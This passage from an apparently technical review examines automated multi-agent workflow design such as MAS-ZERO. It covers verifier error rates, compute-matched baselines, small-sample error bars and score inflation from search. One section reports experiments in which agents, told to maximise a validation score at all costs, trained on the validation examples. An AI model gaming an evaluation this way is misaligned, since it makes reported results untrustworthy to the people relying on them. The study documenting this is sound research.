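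Another possible explanation is how they measured self-judgement. They averaged the judge's verdicts only over correct runs, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score. Lu and colleagues found that models too readily accept their own wrong answers, which this measure wouldn't detect. The results from Lu and colleagues are therefore the better guide for picking a judge, at least for short answers.

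Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on mathematics and logic than on questions that depend on specialist knowledge, such as those in GPQA. Checking an answer to one of these questions takes about the same knowledge as finding it, so GPQA is a hard benchmark for any selector without outside information.

### Tests that sometimes pass wrong answers

For code, a loop can run tests and discard the candidates that fail. If the tests never passed a wrong program, more attempts would always help. Iyengar gives a formula for tests that do make mistakes. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, τ the share of right candidates that pass, and f the share of wrong ones that pass. If the system picks at random among the candidates that pass, and fails if there are none, its success rate after N attempts is

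(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = a + f(1 − p)

The first factor is the share of passing candidates that are right. No number of attempts can raise success above it. In a made-up case with p = 40%, τ = 90% and f = 30%, the results are:

| Attempts | Coverage (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 |
| 3 | 78 | 60 |
| 5 | 92 | 65 |
| 9 | 99 | 67 |

After five attempts, coverage still grows but success barely changes. For harder problems with p = 10%, the limit drops to 25%.

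With one attempt, the check can only lower the success rate, because it may reject a right answer when there is no other to return. Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt with a model that checks software patches lowered success on SWE-bench Verified from 32.5% to 25.1%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same limit with human-written unit tests. Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs pass more often, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because weaker models write far more wrong programs. If the weaker model is right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and all correct programs pass, then at those pass rates about 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are wrong, compared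 with 3% of the stronger model's.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong answers, since a hidden bug can be worse than no program. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so an answer that is accepted only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed this pattern for mathematical answers by having human experts recheck those that a verifier had accepted.

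Better verifiers raise the limit. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a model that predicts a test report for each patch without running the tests. Using this model to choose among eight patches raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two earlier verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

Ke and colleagues skip their selection step for software tasks because, they say, the compiler directly determines whether a patch is correct. This leaves unclear how MAS-ZERO chooses among its candidates. If it used the benchmark's own tests to choose, the reported 25.83% would be coverage, the share of tasks where at least one candidate passed, and comparing it with systems that submitted a single patch would be unfair.

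### When retrieved text supports a wrong answer

On Frames, a set of questions that require facts from several web pages, MAS-ZERO scored 65.18%, while debate alone scored 70.45% and self-refine 67.89%. Both methods are among MAS-ZERO's basic blocks. If debate did as well as a block as it did alone, always returning its answer would have beaten the meta-agent's choices. But the sample had only about 80 questions, so MAS-ZERO trailed debate by about four questions.

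Ke and colleagues suspect that the search agent's mistakes were hard to spot because retrieved text supported them. This is plausible, since a judge that sees only the answer and its quotations cannot tell whether a better source exists. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this limitation for judges confined to the text they are given. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges detected many more errors when they saw the source an answer came from, but that a plausible wrong document led them to report more errors in answers that had none. On Frames, such a document could make the meta-agent reject a right answer as well as accept a wrong one.

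A small experiment in *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) also suggests that the judge is part of the problem. On 30 HotpotQA questions, a judge choosing among four candidates was right three times, while the first candidate was right four times and the majority vote six times. But the candidates themselves may all be wrong. According to *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026), research agents tend to repeat the same errors across runs, and no selection rule can help when there is no correct candidate to choose. Ke and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations by counting the Frames questions on which the meta-agent rejected a correct candidate.

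## Measuring the gain against simpler uses of the same compute

A design loop uses far more model calls than a single answer, and extra calls tend to raise accuracy however they are used. Testing whether the design process itself helps therefore requires comparing the loop with a simpler method that uses the same model, feedback and amount of computation. The simpler method can make several independent attempts and pick one, or revise a single answer repeatedly. If the loop beats a single answer but not these alternatives, its users could get the same benefit without a meta-agent.

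*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem using an earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which five agents answered each question separately and then debated. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single agent averaged 67.0% and the debate averaged 71.5%, so the debate seemed to add 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the agents' answers from before the debate averaged 74.7%. The whole gain therefore came from having five attempts at each question, and debating afterwards lowered the average by about three points.

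In an audit of five published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single answer from the same model. In 53 of them, the team was no longer ahead when the model could sample several answers and combine them. Most of these studies started from a sceptical view of multi-agent systems, so the proportion may be lower in the literature as a whole.

### Matching the budget

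No two methods use exactly the same number of tokens, dollars, seconds and tool calls, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require an exact match. Researchers can claim a gain only if their system beats a simpler method that had at least as much of each resource they set out to match. A gain is ruled out if a simpler method did at least as well with no more of any of those resources.

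Feedback is also a resource, so if a loop has access to unit test results, the simpler method should too.

Giving each method the same number of candidate answers does not give them the same compute budget. Ke and colleagues compared MAS-ZERO, which has nine candidates, with self-consistency over nine samples and with nine rounds each of debate and self-refine. Self-consistency takes nine model calls, debate between two agents takes 19 including the final decision, and self-refine takes up to 19. In the hexagon example, five runs of a workflow redesigned by MAS-ZERO would take 60 calls, not counting those for the basic blocks and the meta-agent.

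Calls also differ in length, because agents in a team read one another's output. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes itself. The first term counts the calls, and the second adds the cost of reading. For two agents, two rounds and r = 0.8, the four calls cost as much as 5.6 samples. In an experiment with five agents and three rounds, 15 calls used as many tokens as about 22 samples.

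In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran MAS-ZERO with GPT-4o on 166 GPQA questions for $259.80, while self-consistency with five samples cost $12.60. For $259.80, self-consistency could have used about 100 samples per question. Voting over 100 samples might not be much more accurate than voting over ten, but a comparison with nine samples can't show whether MAS-ZERO is a good use of the money.

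Ke and colleagues plot accuracy against cost, and no other method in their plots is both cheaper and more accurate than MAS-ZERO. But the plots don't include self-consistency with enough samples to cost as much as MAS-ZERO, so they don't show whether MAS-ZERO is more accurate at equal cost.

### Fixed teams at the same compute

Some fixed teams beat repeated sampling. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They allowed each method up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought. One method was mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model draft answers, further layers of copies rewrite them given all the drafts, and a last call combines the results.

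| Method | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Single chain of thought | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | 68.7 |
| Debate, 4 agents and 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4 |

Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size tested. Self-refinement did worse than a single answer.

The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points over self-consistency are small, given that each score is based on 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Wunderlich and colleagues also picked each method's best setting on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary, compared with one for self-consistency, so they had more chances to score well by luck.

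Sajjadi Mohammadabadi got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. With the same number of tokens, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below self-consistency, and debate scored 1.5 points below, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The results may differ between the studies because the final call has to tell good drafts from bad ones, which a larger model does better. People designed the teams in both studies, so neither tests whether a meta-agent's designs are worth the compute they use.

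### Five rounds on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues, in their study of harness evolution, ran that test on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and averaged two runs of each experiment. Every method started from the same minimal harness, which gave the agent a command line and nothing else, and had a budget of five attempts per task:

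- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts, and the model picks the one it thinks is best.
- Sequential refinement makes one attempt, summarises it, tries again with the summary in view, and returns the fifth attempt.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, lets a meta-agent rewrite the shared harness in response, and repeats this until it has tried five harnesses.
- Per-task harness revision does the same for each task separately, so every task ends up with its own harness. The paper calls this harness scaling.

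Per-task revision is the closest of the four to MAS-ZERO, which also redesigns for one problem at a time. In a second set of experiments, each method could use the unit test results to choose its final attempt. The table gives the average over the three models.

| Method | Success without tests (%) | Solved at least once in five attempts, with tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial harness | 68.2 | 67.6 (one attempt) |
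| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Per-task harness revision | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt and scored lower than parallel sampling with all three models. The gap was widest with GPT-5.4, where evolution scored 69.7% and parallel sampling 79.2%. Per-task revision did about as well as parallel sampling and had the best result with Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.0%.

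The comparison without tests somewhat favors parallel sampling, because it is the only method that chooses among its attempts. The other methods use the last round's result, and returning the last answer had roughly halved MAS-ZERO's average accuracy. Refinement and per-task revision might have done better with a selection step. The results with tests support this, because every method could then select among its attempts, and these two overtook parallel sampling.

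Wang and colleagues also report pass@1, which they define as the average success rate over all attempts, for the experiments with tests. Parallel sampling has the highest average at 82.0%, followed by refinement at 76.9%, per-task revision at 75.5% and evolution at 69.7%. But independent attempts with the initial harness succeed only about 68% of the time, so the 82.0% must be the result after the tests have picked the best of five. It also equals the share of tasks that parallel sampling solved at least once. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the fairer comparison.

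Wang and colleagues measured single attempts with GPT-5.4 mini once for each set of experiments, and got 59.4% and 56.9% with the same harness. That 2.5-point difference is a rough measure of chance. The difference between refinement and per-task revision is only 1.5 points, so it means very little. With ten attempts instead of five, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 94.4% of the tasks at least once with per-task revision and 93.1% with refinement, a difference of about one task.

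Overall, evolving one harness for all tasks did worse than both simpler methods when tests were available, and it beat neither when they weren't. Per-task revision was competitive but had no clear advantage over refining the answer directly. Neither budget includes the compute used to rewrite the harness. Wang and colleagues describe this amount as very small, but including it would strengthen the case against the two harness methods.

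A shared harness could still be worth the compute spent finding it if it helped with new tasks, since parallel sampling takes the same compute every time. In a separate experiment, though, the evolved harness brought no average gain on tasks outside the search.

### Why a better harness made so little difference

Wang and colleagues suggest two main reasons. Models already solve most of Terminal-Bench, and the remaining tasks may be too hard for the model with any harness. The harness may also matter little on this benchmark, since a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks current models can solve.

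The edits fit this explanation. On a task that involves compiling a program called CompCert, the agent kept installing the wrong version of a required tool and running out of time. The meta-agent wrote the right version into the harness and allowed longer waits, and the third attempt succeeded. A capable agent could have discovered the same facts during a single attempt. Such notes save time on tasks the agent could have solved without them, but they don't enable it to solve the hardest ones, and the growing prompt can distract it.

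The study's main limit is that its Terminal-Bench experiments tested only one evolution algorithm, Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that imports harnesses from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues discuss two others, Meta-Harness and AEVO, but did not run them. Newer algorithms might also do better. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) describes one that produces ten candidate harnesses over ten rounds, with one attempt per task in each round. The same 89 tasks are used for both the search and the final score, on the grounds that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. A matched comparison would give an agent with the initial harness up to ten attempts at each task.

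### Long games

Wang and colleagues expected redesign to help more on hard, unfamiliar tasks with rich feedback, so they also tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human. If a person needs 20 actions for a level and the agent needs 40, the agent gets (20/40)² = 25% for that level.

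Each agent had 2,000 actions per game. The harness stayed fixed in one version, while in others the agent could revise its notes or the entire harness, including tools it wrote for itself.

| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only its play | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its play and its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its play and the whole harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Full revision beat the fixed harness on 19 of the 25 games with Claude and on 18 with GPT, so a few lucky games can't explain the difference. In one game, the player must match symbols that may be rotated or mirrored. With notes alone, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols, tried combination after combination and solved one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program to compare the symbols under every rotation and reflection and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

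The budgets are equal only in the number of actions. The scoring rules don't count thinking or running one's own tools, and the Claude agent with full revision ran its own tools about 130 times per game, so it may have used much more computation than the agent with the fixed harness. The full-revision agent also had commands for writing and running programs, which the fixed harness apparently lacked. Comparing it with an agent that could write programs from the start but had no procedure for revising its harness would show how much of the gain comes from the revising.

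The gain probably also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues chose models that had not yet mastered the games. Full revision could not raise the scores of the newer Claude Opus 5.0, which they note had already achieved perfect scores on all 25 games using the original version of their starting harness, with revisable notes.

On EdgeBench, the agents had 12 hours to write and improve programs that play existing computer games, such as NetHack. This budget is stricter because it included the time the meta-agent spent editing the harness. Per-task revision raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. There were only five games, and with GPT-5.4 about 70% of the gain came from one of them, a theme park simulator.

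In both sets of games, the agent revised its harness for one game at a time and got a reliable score from the game itself. The results are encouraging for loops that have such a score, but they provide little evidence about loops that rely on a model's critique, like those that brought no clear gain on Terminal-Bench without tests.

### Reading MAS-ZERO's results

In their abstract, Ke and colleagues report that MAS-ZERO's average gain is as high as 16.69% on reasoning tasks, 16.66% on coding, and 5.45% on agentic tasks, which require web searches. These figures are percentage points, and each is the lead over a weak baseline. The lead over the best baseline is more useful for choosing a method.

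| Tasks and model | Lead over the weakest baseline | Lead over the strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, GPT-4o | 16.69 (self-refine) | 8.05 (AFlow) |
| Reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B | 14.01 (ADAS) | 3.26 (self-refine) |
| Reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B | 11.63 (debate) | 0.63 (AFlow) |
| Reasoning, o3-mini | 12.27 (chain of thought) | 1.16 (debate) |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 16.66 (chain of thought) | 9.58 (AFlow) |
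| Coding, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.07 (self-refine) | 10.07 (AFlow and debate) |
| Web search, GPT-4o | 5.45 (chain of thought) | 0.12 (debate) |

The first row leaves out ADAS, which has no average because it scored zero on AIME24. Picking the strongest baseline after seeing the results is slightly unfair to MAS-ZERO, since that baseline may have scored highest partly by luck. Still, the right-hand column is much closer to what a user would gain by switching to MAS-ZERO.

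The paper's text also gives MAS-ZERO a 13.03-point lead over AFlow with GPT-4o. The table gives that lead as 8.05 points and lists 13.03 for a different method, MAS-GPT, so the figure in the text looks like a copying error.

Averaging scores from two benchmarks of different sizes can change which method ranks higher. With o3-mini, MAS-ZERO's scores correspond to 27 of 30 correct answers on AIME24 and 152 of 198 on GPQA, while debate's correspond to 26 and 154. Debate answered one more question correctly overall, but MAS-ZERO has the higher average because each AIME24 question has more than six times the weight of a GPQA question.

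The lead in web search is just as fragile. The scores imply that MAS-ZERO solved 12 of 127 BrowseComp questions, self-consistency solved 11, and debate solved five. On Frames, debate solved about four more questions than MAS-ZERO.

Using a stronger model can also help more than improving the design. When o3-mini designed workflows for GPT-4o agents, the workflows averaged 48.38% on the reasoning tasks. o3-mini averaged 71.11% with a single chain of thought, so it was better used to answer the questions directly. Jwalapuram and colleagues similarly found that GPT-5 with self-consistency reliably beat automatically designed teams of GPT-4o agents and used less than half as many tokens.

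### Error bars on 24 questions

AIME24 had 24 test questions, so each one is worth 4.2 points. If a method answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of their kind, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For MAS-ZERO's 33.33% with GPT-4o, this is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 24), or 9.6 points. A rough 95% interval runs from 14% to 52%.

Ke and colleagues report a spread of ±5.89 points for this result, based on three runs on the same 24 questions. This spread measures how much the score changes when the model runs again, but not how much it would change with other questions of the same kind. The standard error covers both sources of chance for a single run, so the smaller spread does not mean the result is more precise.

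With 24 questions, a standard deviation of 5.89 across three runs is possible only if two runs had the same number of correct answers and the third differed by exactly three. MAS-ZERO's lead over AFlow on AIME24 is also three questions, so it is no larger than the difference between two runs of MAS-ZERO.

Comparing two methods question by question is more sensitive, because hard questions are hard for both. At best, MAS-ZERO solved everything AFlow solved and three more questions. If the two methods were equally good and differed on three questions, one of them would solve all three and the other none a quarter of the time. Even then, a single run on AIME24 can't establish a lead of this size.

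MAS-ZERO leads AFlow by 3.6 points on GPQA, but the standard error with 166 questions is 3.9 points. Over both benchmarks, MAS-ZERO answered about nine more of the 190 questions correctly than AFlow. This is mild evidence that it was better, but Ke and colleagues overstate the result when they call MAS-ZERO "significantly stronger" than the baselines with only three exceptions.

The formula can also understate the noise when agents hold long conversations. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare systems for sharing information between attempts at 100 customer service tasks. On the first attempt there was nothing to share yet, so any difference between the systems was due to chance. In one experiment, two of them differed by 18 points, which was statistically significant. When they repeated the experiment, the same two systems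 differed by three points in the other direction. A language model also played the customer, and differences in its first message could send two runs down different paths. The size of the noise is specific to this model and benchmark, but any comparison that rests on a hundred tasks is worth repeating.

### The software result and a rerun

With GPT-4o, MAS-ZERO solved 62 of 240 SWE-Bench-Lite tasks and AFlow solved 39. The difference is about 2.6 standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. But Ke and colleagues don't explain how MAS-ZERO chose among its candidate patches. It may have submitted its last patch or the first one that ran, or it may have used the benchmark's own tests to pick a correct one.

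If the tests were used to select the final patch, repeated attempts alone could explain the result. A single chain of thought solved 9.17% of the tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, nine independent attempts at that rate would include a correct patch for 58% of them. The real figure would be far lower, because the model fails some tasks on every attempt, but it could plausibly reach MAS-ZERO's 25.83%. Ke and colleagues could settle this by applying the same selection method to nine ordinary attempts.

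Jwalapuram and colleagues, who include several of MAS-ZERO's original developers, later ran the system again and compared it with a vote over five samples. These are the results with GPT-5:

| Benchmark | Self-consistency (%) | Cost | MAS-ZERO (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 87.35 | $46 | 86.75 | $637 |
| Mathematics from Humanity's Last Exam | 33.92 | $116 | 38.20 | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 57.09 | $286 | 45.52 | $998 |
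| BrowseComp-Plus | 83.92 | $67 | 71.63 | $1,370 |

Across four models and five benchmarks, MAS-ZERO beat self-consistency in five of 18 comparisons, all five on GPQA or the mathematics questions. Self-consistency did better in the other 13. It also cost less in the 12 of those for which MAS-ZERO's cost is listed, which rules out a gain from MAS-ZERO at that cost. It is unclear whether MAS-ZERO's five wins would hold if self-consistency had the same budget, because MAS-ZERO cost between four and 11 times as much in the four cases with a clearly listed cost.

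The comparison somewhat favors self-consistency, because Jwalapuram and colleagues list the best score they observed for it. That choice could easily explain the difference on GPQA with GPT-5, but not the 12-point difference on each of the last two benchmarks.

On SWE-Bench Lite with GPT-4o, MAS-ZERO solved 15.17% of the tasks in the rerun, fewer than a single chain of thought (20.02%). In the rerun a model chose among the candidates, so the drop from the original score is consistent with the suspicion that the original score relied on the benchmark's tests. The drop doesn't prove this, because the set-ups clearly differed in other ways. The single chain of thought also did more than twice as well as in the original paper.

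In the rerun, the redesigned workflows seem to have seldom affected the outcome. With GPT-4o, the selection step chose the first candidate, the plain chain-of-thought answer, more than 45% of the time and answers from the later rounds of redesign less than 15% of the time. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards whatever comes first in the prompt. Some of this bias may be harmless, because it makes no difference which candidate the model picks when several give the same answer.

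They found a similar pattern in AFlow's designs. Seven of the 14 workflows they examined ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency with three samples. Four of those seven did worse than ordinary self-consistency with five samples.

A team of agents can still beat repeated sampling. Jwalapuram and colleagues also built one by hand for finance puzzles in which the solver has to find share prices in long tables and work out which investor reached a target first. With GPT-5, the team solved 96.5% of the puzzles for $555, while self-consistency solved 57.0% for $478. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the two methods did not have the same tools. In the team, ordinary Python code passed the work between agents and made the final comparison. A single agent that could write and run Python would be a fairer baseline. Without that test, it is unclear how much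 of the 39.5-point lead comes from dividing up the work.

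## Working out how much a search inflates its own score

A comparison is unfair if one of the scores comes from the search that produced the design, even when the budgets match. The winning score in a search is partly luck, and score inflation is the amount by which it exceeds the design's true success rate. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of this inflation.

### The best of many noisy scores

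Suppose a meta-agent writes 20 designs, and each of them solves exactly half of all problems of the relevant kind. The loop scores each one on 20 problems and keeps the highest scorer.

The standard error of one design's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11.2 percentage points, so scores of 8 or 13 out of 20 are common. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring design will therefore average about 50 + 1.87 × 11.2 = 71% in the search, but 50% on new problems.

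In general, for K equally good designs with a true success rate p, scored on n problems,

average winning score ≈ p + κ × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where κ is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four designs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table gives the winner's average score in percent when every design's true rate is 50%.

| Problems | 5 designs | 20 designs | 100 designs |
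|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 71 | 78 |
| 200 | 54 | 57 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 53 | 54 |

The number of problems affects the inflation much more than the number of designs does. Increasing the number of designs from 20 to 100 raises the inflation by about a third, while cutting the number of problems from 200 to 20 more than triples it.

Running each design several times on the same problems, as AFlow does, averages out only the variation between runs. A design that happens to suit those particular problems will still score too high, however many times it is run.

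The same formula applies to a critic that gives noisy scores, so loops without labels inflate their scores too. Any bias in the critic adds to this inflation.

### Why real searches usually inflate less

The formula assumes that all designs are equally good and that their errors are independent. Neither assumption is quite true, and both tend to make the estimate too high.

If some designs really are better, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of the true success rates and e the standard error of a score. The average inflation is then

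κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Suppose the 20 designs average 50% and their true rates have a standard deviation of five points:

| Winner's average lead over the average design, in points | 20 problems | 200 problems |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| True | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Inflation | 19.1 | 3.8 |

With 200 problems, the winner looks less impressive but is twice as far ahead of the average design in reality.

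A search inflates its score less when its designs are related. Twenty variants of one workflow tend to solve the same problems, so an easy set raises all their scores together and gives none an advantage. If the errors of any two designs have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would lower the winning score in the first example from 71% to 65%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured this overlap in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. Between 44% and 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite. The rewrites shared the rest, which lowers the inflation by roughly a quarter to a third.

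The overlap can be much larger in other kinds of search. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines automated searches for machine learning models on 58 datasets. It compares the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that had the best validation score. After 80 candidates, the difference was 0.27 percentage points, compared with 1.30 from a formula that assumes independent errors. That formula uses √(2 ln K), which is higher than κ, but using κ only lowers the estimate to about 1.1. The comparison is also rough because many of the searches ended before 80 candidates. For a list of designs written in advance, the formula for independent errors is best treated as a cautious upper estimate.

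### ADAS and six AIME questions

Ke and colleagues cite the rival method ADAS as a warning against validation sets. With GPT-4o, ADAS selected its design on six AIME24 questions and then solved none of the other 24.

Plain chain of thought solved 8.33% of the test questions with GPT-4o. If a search tried 30 designs with that success rate and independent errors, the best would solve 2.2 of the six validation questions on average, or 37%. A validation score of two out of six would therefore be no evidence that the search had found anything useful.

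The zero itself is weaker evidence than it looks. A design no better or worse than plain chain of thought would also fail all 24 questions about 12% of the time, if the questions were equally hard. The results with other models are less dramatic:

| Questions solved out of 24 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| ADAS | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| AFlow | 5 | 8 | 8 |

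AFlow had the same small validation set and beat plain chain of thought with all three models, so having only six questions can't fully explain ADAS's failure. On GPQA, where the validation set had 32 questions, ADAS scored within about three points of plain chain of thought with every model. The results tables don't include the winning ADAS design's score on the six validation questions, so we can tell from the zero that the search failed, but not how much it inflated its score.

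### When each result shapes the next design

So far, we have assumed that all the designs could have been written before any were scored. In a refinement loop, the meta-agent writes each design after seeing how earlier ones scored on the same problems. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores far more, because one design can combine features that scored well by luck in several earlier ones.

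As an extreme example, suppose 200 designs answer 200 yes/no questions by guessing at random. The best of them will score about 60%. Now suppose the loop reverses the answers of every design that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all 200. The vote will score about 79% on these questions and still 50% on new ones, because each score contains a little information about the correct answers and the vote combines it. To reach 79% by picking the best of a fixed list of random guessers, the list would need more than 10¹⁶ designs.

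A well-designed meta-agent would not do this deliberately, but it would accumulate information about the problems in a similar way if it added a hint to the prompt after each failure and kept the hints that raised the score.

In practice, the inflation seems to level off. In the main experiment of *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, it had reached 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds with 16 problems, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256. One possible reason is that a lucky design is hard to replace, which the paper calls "lock-in". Later designs must beat its inflated score, so they need a larger measured gain to be accepted. With 16 problems, changes accepted after the first overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points that a model of fresh problems predicted. Lock-in limits further inflation, but it may also cause the search to reject real improvements.

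Stricter rules for accepting a change did not solve the problem. Under one rule, the search chose the best rewrite on half of the problems and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 problems, this rule's final designs were 1.6 points worse on average than those from accepting any measured gain, a difference that could be due to chance. A standard significance test did clearly worse on one set of tasks because it rejected too many good changes.

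### A margin that allows for adaptive reuse

A different approach is to calculate a margin of error that holds however the search chose its design. For a single design fixed before anyone looks at the problems, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies. The probability that its score on n problems is more than ε away from its true success rate is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). For M designs fixed in advance, the probability that at least one of them is that far off is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

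ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, all M scores are within ε of their true values. The margin ε therefore holds for whichever design the search picks, even if the designs' errors are correlated. For 20 designs and δ = 5%, ε is 41 points with 20 problems and 13 points with 200. This is about twice the average inflation calculated earlier, because the margin also has to cover unusually lucky outcomes.

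A meta-agent that invents designs as it goes has no fixed list of them, but if it receives very little feedback, the designs it could write form a finite set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses a related idea to keep machine learning competition leaderboards accurate when participants submit repeatedly. Its algorithm publishes a rounded score and updates it only when a new submission is better than the previous best.

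Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to one bit. After each submission, the agent learns only whether that submission beat the best so far. Apart from randomness unrelated to the validation data, the agent's next design depends only on the replies it has received, so each possible series of replies leads to one design. M is the number of possible series.

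The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. If the agent may make T submissions, the other j − 1 improvements can fall among the remaining T − 1 submissions in

N = (T − 1)! / ((j − 1)! × (T − j)!)

ways. The margin for the j-th improvement comes from putting N in place of M and dividing δ by the maximum number of improvements. With 50 submissions, up to seven improvements and δ = 5%, the margins are:

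| | Possible series of replies | Margin with 5,000 examples | Margin with 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First improvement | 1 | 2.4 points | 25 points |
| Seventh improvement | about 14 million | 4.7 points | 50 points |

Allowing for 14 million possible series only doubles the margin, because the formula takes a logarithm and then a square root. The number of examples has a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues used 45 tasks to guide one of their harness searches. With a margin of 50 points, a design that scores 60% could have a true success rate from 10% to 100%. Even the first margin, which involves no adaptive reuse, is too wide to be useful.

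The margin also holds only if the agent learns nothing else about the validation problems. Most design loops break this condition because their critic reads full records of runs on the same problems used for scoring. A loop could meet it by using one set of problems for the records and another for the one-bit replies. Its developers would also have to fix the maximum numbers of submissions and improvements before starting.

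One-bit feedback doesn't necessarily slow the search down. Bertran and colleagues gave it to agents that were training machine learning models. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on unseen data as agents that received full scores. Because these were ordinary models, a search over multi-agent workflows might lose more from the missing detail.

### Evidence that agents overfit very little

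The worst case is rare in ordinary machine learning. Researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years, and improvements on them have mostly carried over to new data. Bertran and colleagues suggest that good strategies can be described in a few words, and a description that short has little room for details of the validation set.

They tested this with three separate copies of Claude Opus. An explorer worked on a model for up to several hundred rounds, seeing only the model's validation score. A compressor read the record and summarised the strategy in a short prompt. A reproducer built a model from that prompt, with the training data but no access to the validation set or the explorer's code. One prompt for an image classifier listed little more than the layer sizes, the learning rate and the batch size.

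The explorers' scores on validation data and unseen data were close on all eight datasets. With summaries of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit by letting them read the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, typically because the agent had trained its model on the validation examples. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the validation score at all 38 of these checkpoints. They also failed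 at six of the other 64, so the test gives some false alarms.

This is good evidence that failure to reproduce can expose overfitting, but the short summary alone guarantees very little. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the formula for a 32-token summary gives a margin of about 20 points even with 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because most 32-token strings are not sensible strategies.

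The test may also be less reliable for workflows built on few problems. Thousands of memorised examples can't fit in a 128-token summary, but a single sentence that overfits a prompt can. For example, Wang and colleagues' meta-agent wrote the right version of a tool into its harness, and a short summary could include that. In principle, three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 are enough to encode the answers to 45 yes/no questions.

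### Noisy evaluation or memorised data

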